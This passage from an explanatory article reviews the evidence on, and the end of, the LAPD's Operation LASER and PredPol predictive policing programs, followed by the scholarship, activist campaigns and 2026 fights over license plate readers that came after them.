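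In the inspector general's more recent figures, violent crime fell 5 percent inside LASER Zones and 4 percent outside them from 2017 to 2018. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas and the same or worse in the other six. The recorded hours of police presence were also unreliable, because parked, empty cars accounted for 51 percent of them. Three areas had drawn a zone around a police facility, so every car in the lot counted as "dosage." The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about either program.

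Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol in a randomized trial. On each of 510 days in three LAPD areas, they randomly chose whether officers would get boxes from the software or from a human analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The software was better at forecasting. Its boxes contained 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' boxes.

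The well-known 7.4 percent reduction in crime is less certain. The researchers fitted a line relating each day's crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days when the software chose the boxes, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per week in each area than the 58.2 estimated without patrols in the boxes. The 7.4 percent is a reduction from that estimate, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates the method "Promising," wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

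The estimated effect of the analysts' patrols was less than half as large and was not statistically significant. The gap could easily have arisen by chance, so it does not establish that the software's patrols worked better. A rough test of the difference, calculated from the published estimates and p-values, gives a p-value of about 0.4. In Foothill, there were 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. The researchers also did not randomize patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they may have had less free time on days with more crime. More patrol time could therefore have coincided with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

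By 2019 the department was no longer closely following the conditions of the experiment. During the trial, officers spent about ten hours a day in the software's boxes in each area, and the average visit to a box lasted 20 minutes. In January 2019 officers averaged about two hours a day per area, though the LAPD measured the time differently.

The trial's seven authors all disclosed a connection to PredPol or to a participating police force. Five held stock in the company, including two co-founders. Of the other two, one worked for the LAPD and one for Kent Police in England, where the team tested the forecasts without sending out patrols. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the financial conflict makes the result less convincing. It adds that RAND, a research organization, ran a randomized evaluation of a different forecasting program in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no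 meaningful drop in property crime.

Two of PredPol's founders co-wrote the main study of racial bias, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used arrests from the same Los Angeles trial. It found more arrests in the predicted locations, which higher crime there seemed to explain, but no statistically significant difference in the minority share of arrests between days when the software chose the locations and days when analysts did. The analysts had also worked from maps of past crime, so they were not a neutral benchmark. In April 2019, graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote to the commission asking it to reject Jeff Brantingham's research because he was evaluating a product he had helped create.

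### The end of Operation LASER and PredPol

Moore announced in a memo on April 5, 2019 that the bulletins would end permanently. Officers would go back to tracking people on parole or recently released from jail. The Associated Press (2019), citing the Los Angeles Times, called the changes a concession to criticism in the audit and from privacy groups.

Four days later, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked Moore why he would not "push the pause button" on the location-based programs while the department revised them, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Moore replied that dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared revising the programs while still using them to "working on your car as it drives down the highway." The next day, Moore and other department leaders ended what remained of Operation LASER. The Los Angeles Times'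 *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) quotes a spokesman: "We discontinued LASER because we want to reassess the data. It was inconsistent."

The LAPD kept using PredPol for another year. On October 15, 2019, the department promised a manual, a unit to oversee data-driven strategies, periodic public reports and consultation with community groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data*. Officers would also stop using their computers to log the time they spent in the boxes, although the inspector general had asked for more accurate records of that time. Moore said the department needed location-based strategies and denied that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Hamid Khan, who had sent the commission a letter against PredPol signed by more than 400 academics, accused the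 LAPD of "sanitizing" the program.

After police declared the audience an unlawful assembly, the commission voted 3–0 to accept the changes. Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa had recused herself because her nonprofit had taken a $7,500 donation from the company in 2014.

Moore ended the use of PredPol in a memo dated April 15, 2020. He said the pandemic had forced the city to freeze new contracts and cut spending, BuzzFeed News reported. He put the projected cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars," according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A year earlier the inspector general had noted that the company was providing the software for free, so the saving was presumably on a contract the department had not yet signed.

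### How much the report contributed

The coalition deserves considerable credit for the end of Operation LASER. It got the review it asked for, and the department suspended the Chronic Offender Program within weeks of the hearing at which the coalition spoke. The inspector general noted that some areas seemed to have stopped giving bulletins to officers because of community concerns. The department's proposed revision would have removed gang membership and "quality" contacts from the selection process, to reduce discretion and possible bias. The inspector general recommended fixing the program, so his audit alone does not explain why the department abandoned it. When the department did so, Goldsmith thanked the community members "who have raised concerns for a long time."

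It is harder to say how much of this was due to the report itself. The coalition was also suing, protesting and testifying, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the programs too. The most damaging numbers, such as the 112 people with no points, came from a police database that the inspector general had to open. The report's main contribution was probably getting him to examine that database.

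The evidence that activists ended the program is weaker for PredPol. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) said that "activists didn't kill it," while Khan told BuzzFeed News that the decision was clearly the result of organizing. The commission had sided with Moore over the coalition only six months before, and police departments elsewhere had been dropping the software because officers learned little new from it. The pandemic explains the timing of the decision but not why the department chose to cut PredPol. Two years of protest over a program with no proven benefit had probably made it easy to give up.

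## Scholarship and later policy fights, 2019 to 2026

### How scholars used the report

Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh studied *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* itself as a model for resisting algorithms, so she relied more on the coalition's method than on its figures. In an abstract for the university's *Controversies in the Data Society 2020* (2020), she described it as an "activist investigative report" that exposes the politics behind how data are produced and interpreted.

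Sarah Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil* (2020) is based on her fieldwork inside the LAPD, which makes it independent evidence about the same programs. She had already described the feedback loop in a 2017 article, "Big Data Surveillance." Brayne learned of the loop from police, while the coalition used records and residents' accounts. Their agreement makes the loop more credible, but neither measured how often it put someone on a list.

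*Fiduciary Responsibility* (2023), a paper on public trust in automated decisions, uses the LAPD as a case study of a "black box effect." The term fits Operation LASER poorly, because the program's rules were simple and the department had merely not released the current version.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues compared 40 campaigns against algorithms, including PredPol. They found a common sequence of discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death." Events in Los Angeles match this sequence quite well. Organizations that dropped an algorithm usually did not revisit decisions they had made with it. The study also describes "reincarnation," in which an abandoned tool reappears in another product or place. The coalition says much the same about the LAPD after 2020, but this resemblance does not show that the coalition influenced the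 study.

### The dispute over academic involvement

The coalition's complaint about universities became an open conflict at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where PredPol's co-founder Jeff Brantingham was a professor of anthropology. In May 2019 a columnist for the student newspaper wrote that his algorithm perpetuated racial profiling. Andrea Bertozzi, who directed the university's applied mathematics program, replied in the Daily Bruin (2019) that the accusations had no merit and that there was "a lot of misinformation" about Brantingham's work. Bertozzi had co-written the paper on the PredPol trial and held stock in the company.

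That October, Hamid Khan sent the Police Commission the academics' letter against PredPol. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said that over 450 people, including UCLA faculty and students, had signed it and were challenging the "ethics and merits" of Brantingham's research. The letter is good evidence that the campaign had won academic support, but it did not change the commission's vote.

A larger protest followed in June 2020, after police killed George Floyd, when more than 1,400 researchers signed a letter urging mathematicians to stop working on predictive policing, according to Portside's *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues to Boycott Police Work in Wake of Killings*. The timing suggests that the national protests prompted the letter. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded that the company never used arrest data "because that has the possibility for officer bias," Haverford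 College reported. Tarik Aougab, a Haverford mathematician who had signed the letter, answered that leaving out arrests would not remove structural bias.

In the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte 2023), Khan praised researchers who follow "the lived experiences of the community" and criticized those who arrive with solutions. By his standard, UCLA had both kinds of researcher. Its Luskin Institute on Inequality and Democracy funded research with the coalition on academic complicity in policing.

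### What PredPol's forecasts showed

Outsiders could not test MacDonald's defense until they had the company's forecasts. In December 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million of them, made for 38 law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. The reporters had found the forecasts on an unsecured server through a page on the LAPD's website. They compared the locations with census data and found that the software forecast more crime in neighborhoods with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino residents, and in poorer neighborhoods. MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete," but the company acknowledged that the forecasts appeared to be its own.

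PredPol did not use race as an input, so the disparity must have come from where police recorded crimes. The forecasts cannot show how much of it reflected real differences in crime rather than differences in reporting or policing. The reporters also could not establish how often officers acted on the forecasts. In Los Angeles, most visits to the boxes had lasted less than a minute.

In 2023, The Markup tested the accuracy of 23,631 crime forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. It used only forecasts for places that police had not patrolled at the time, so deterrence could not explain the misses. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

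A low rate partly results from small boxes and short periods. In the Los Angeles trial, each area had roughly eight relevant crimes a day, and the software's boxes contained fewer than one in twenty of them. Even if a single set of twenty boxes had covered the whole day, only about 2 percent would have contained a crime. Yet the software did better than the human analysts in that trial. The Plainfield figures show that the forecasts had little practical use there, but they don't show that a simpler map would have done better.

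PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, effectively bought it in 2023. The sale ended Geolitica as a company, but SoundThinking already sold a competing product and stayed in the crime forecasting business.

Some later writers treat the effectiveness of predictive policing as more settled than it is. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) write that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have shown no evidence of crime prevention, but the two evaluations they cite tested a program in Shreveport and a list of people in Chicago, not PredPol. They also held a workshop in Britain where 30 police officers, community representatives and academics judged uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated hotspot forecasting called it a medium risk, while all four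 that rated the scoring of individuals called it unacceptable. The evidence from Los Angeles also supports ranking the scoring of individuals as the greater risk.

Dropping the software may not reduce bias either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and developed less bias on average, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the more biased method in a longer simulation. The comparison is relevant to Los Angeles because the LAPD kept policing hot spots after it gave up PredPol.

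### The algorithmic ecology

By then, the coalition had moved beyond arguing about biased data. On March 2, 2020, the coalition and the activist group Free Radicals published "The Algorithmic Ecology," a framework for mapping the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm. The framework grew out of both groups' work against PredPol, according to Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines*. Organizers start by asking who created the algorithm, who benefits from it and what ideology it upholds.

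For PredPol, the map would include the professors who designed the model, the investors who held stock, the commissioners who approved it and the officers who drove to the boxes. It would also include the criminological theories the coalition criticized in 2016. A campaign can then choose a target other than the code, as the academics did in their letter challenging Brantingham's research.

The framework also implies that giving PredPol accurate data would not satisfy the coalition, because its complaint goes beyond biased data. Khan said in the interview that people often understand predictive policing as "racist data in, racist data out, but it's much bigger than that," and pointed to the profits. However, this kind of map cannot show how much each participant contributes to the harm, or whether removing one of them would reduce it.

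Organizers in other campaigns have used the framework against Palantir, gang databases and other targets, according to LSE's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*. *Algorithmic Ecology*, a class page for a technology ethics course, lists it as a reading. These uses are clearer evidence of influence than the many papers that make similar arguments about feedback loops, although the framework is a successor to the 2018 report.

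### Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing

In April 2020, the month it ended PredPol, the LAPD announced a new framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. The department promised to "implement systems that measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability." The previous October, it had committed to written rules, an oversight unit and public reports. By its own account, the department had changed how data-driven policing was supervised and what role the community played in it.

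Khan replied in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (July 14, 2020) that the department had mostly renamed its old programs. The department's handbook called hot spots "micro geographic locations" and cited research from 2011 and earlier, some of it involving Craig Uchida, whose firm had helped create Operation LASER. Khan thought the handbook's "Offender-Based Programs" looked like a reorganized Chronic Offender Program. They would use information about people on parole or probation, those with warrants and anyone with a previous conviction.

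Khan was right that the department still planned to target both people and places, but under the new selection rules street stops alone were less likely to make someone a target, which matters for the feedback loop. Under Operation LASER, a man with no convictions could score highly if he had many field interview cards, but he would not qualify under the new categories. The pool of possible targets probably grew, however, because the new categories included people with an old conviction and no recent stops, who would have scored low under LASER.

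The letter also challenged the evidence in the department's handbook that "targeted supervision" of people with past arrests would reduce reoffending. According to Khan, the Justice Department study cited in the handbook gave only rates of rearrest after prison. Those rates may justify concern about a group, but they do not show that police attention reduces reoffending, and heavier policing can itself raise rearrest rates.

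Khan also wrote that hot spots from 2015 and 2018 lay around the borders of Skid Row but nowhere inside it, which he took as an attempt to quarantine its residents. If the maps came from PredPol, the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The software mainly forecast car theft and burglary, which people may report less often in a district where many residents have neither a car nor a home.

The letter cited the 2018 report's list of the databases and surveillance tools behind Operation LASER. It also cited the Santa Cruz, California, city council's ban on predictive policing that June as a precedent for Los Angeles. Khan did not credit his own campaign with the ban. He demanded an end to the new framework, the Palantir contract and license plate readers.

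### "Automating Banishment"

The coalition developed these claims in *Automating Banishment* (2021), which it described as building on the 2018 report. The new report tied data-driven policing to real estate and displacement. Melendez's *Building Power Against the Stalker State* notes that it covered Skid Row and South Central and put Operation LASER and PredPol alongside the Citywide Nuisance Abatement Program. Oulmane's *Data Driven Policing On Stolen Land* explains that the coalition also placed the programs in a much older history in which colonizers used data to take land.

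*Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition's LPE Project essay based on the report, quotes the creators of Operation LASER as proposing targeted policing in "areas where there is a higher percentage of African-American residents." The creators also singled out areas with less owner-occupied housing. This is stronger evidence of racial targeting than anything in the inspector general's comparison of the list with arrests, because it concerns how the creators chose places, but it does not show that police caused displacement.

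The coalition's figures in the essay need more caution. The coalition wrote that nearly half of the people targeted were Black. The inspector general found that 31 percent of people on the active list were Black, though the two may have counted different groups. The coalition also said that a fifth of listed people had no prior arrests or police contact. This seems to refer to people with zero points, but someone with an older arrest could also have had zero points.

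The essay also reported that police killed six men and boys in or near LASER Zones during six months of 2016, four of them shot in the back. Khan has made a similar connection for Grechario Mack, whom police killed in 2018 at a Crenshaw mall that Khan said was in a zone. The department drew zones where gun violence was highest, so more police shootings might have occurred there even without the program. Finding out whether the program added to them would require comparing the same places before and after it began.

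Emails that the coalition obtained add support to its claim about repackaging. A month after Operation LASER ended, the law professor Andrew Ferguson wrote to an LAPD deputy chief about "predictive policing 2.0" and suggested a "pivot to a more police accountability focus." He proposed something similar to the product manager of a forecasting tool, adding that it could work the same way and "be just pitched differently." The emails do not show that the department took his advice. PredPol did change its slogan, from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing."

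### License plate readers and real-time crime centers

By 2026 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had extended its campaign to real-time crime centers, which its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) calls "spy hubs" fed by license plate readers and other live data. Software for these centers lets police combine immense amounts of data, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). The software can do this without forecasting anything. Like Operation LASER, the centers depend on joining many databases, and plate readers were already among the sources that analysts could search through Palantir. The coalition still recommends the 2018 report, now as an account of "first-generation" programs.

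The LAPD's three-year contract with Flock Safety, which operates 138 cameras in the city, expired on July 11, 2026. Fajardo (2026) reported in *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* that the department stopped working with the company over how it used the data, amid pressure from anti-surveillance activists. Immigrant rights groups feared that federal agencies could use the data for deportations. Chief Jim McDonnell called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool" and said the department would seek a new agreement with stronger protections.

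Three days later, the Police Commission adopted the inspector general's recommendation to stop installing plate readers and signing related contracts until the city had gathered public input and reassessed its vendors. MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) also reports the department's case for the cameras, which is that alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests in two months of 2025. Some of those cars would have been recovered anyway, so the figures overstate the readers' effect. The inspector general also wanted a standard way to record traffic stops that began with an alert. His office had found the same gap in the records in 2019, when it usually could not tell whether Operation LASER had caused a stop.

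The commission nevertheless approved a free three-month trial of plate readers from another company, Axon, that September. The trial would put 30 cameras on streetlights, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Jany (2026) reported in *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* that the contract included terms on data ownership, limited use and regular audits. The City Council voted 10–4 on October 6 to take up the decision itself.

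Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit, oversight of data sharing and tighter limits on access before the trial began. His motion to send it back failed on October 27 with 9 votes in favor and 6 against, one short of the 10 it needed, so the trial could go ahead in the west San Fernando Valley. MyNewsLA's *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026) describes the arguments. Councilwoman Traci Park said the system did not identify drivers or record their race or immigration status. That limits what the cameras collect, but police can look up a plate's registered owner in another database. Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez said the promised oversight policies did not exist and warned that the cameras could put immigrant families at risk.

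Soto-Martinez's proposals were the kind of reform that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejects. Since its campaign against Suspicious Activity Reporting, the coalition has argued that better rules help police expand surveillance. The LAPD's critics on the council shared the coalition's distrust of the department but not its demand for abolition. The council's debate was mostly about immigration enforcement and data sharing, so the 2018 report is unlikely to have been a direct source for it.

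The most recent decision concerned another part of the city. LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026) reported on November 13 that Council District 13, which Soto-Martinez represents, had turned down a donation of plate readers for Western Avenue and was considering cameras without plate-reading technology instead.
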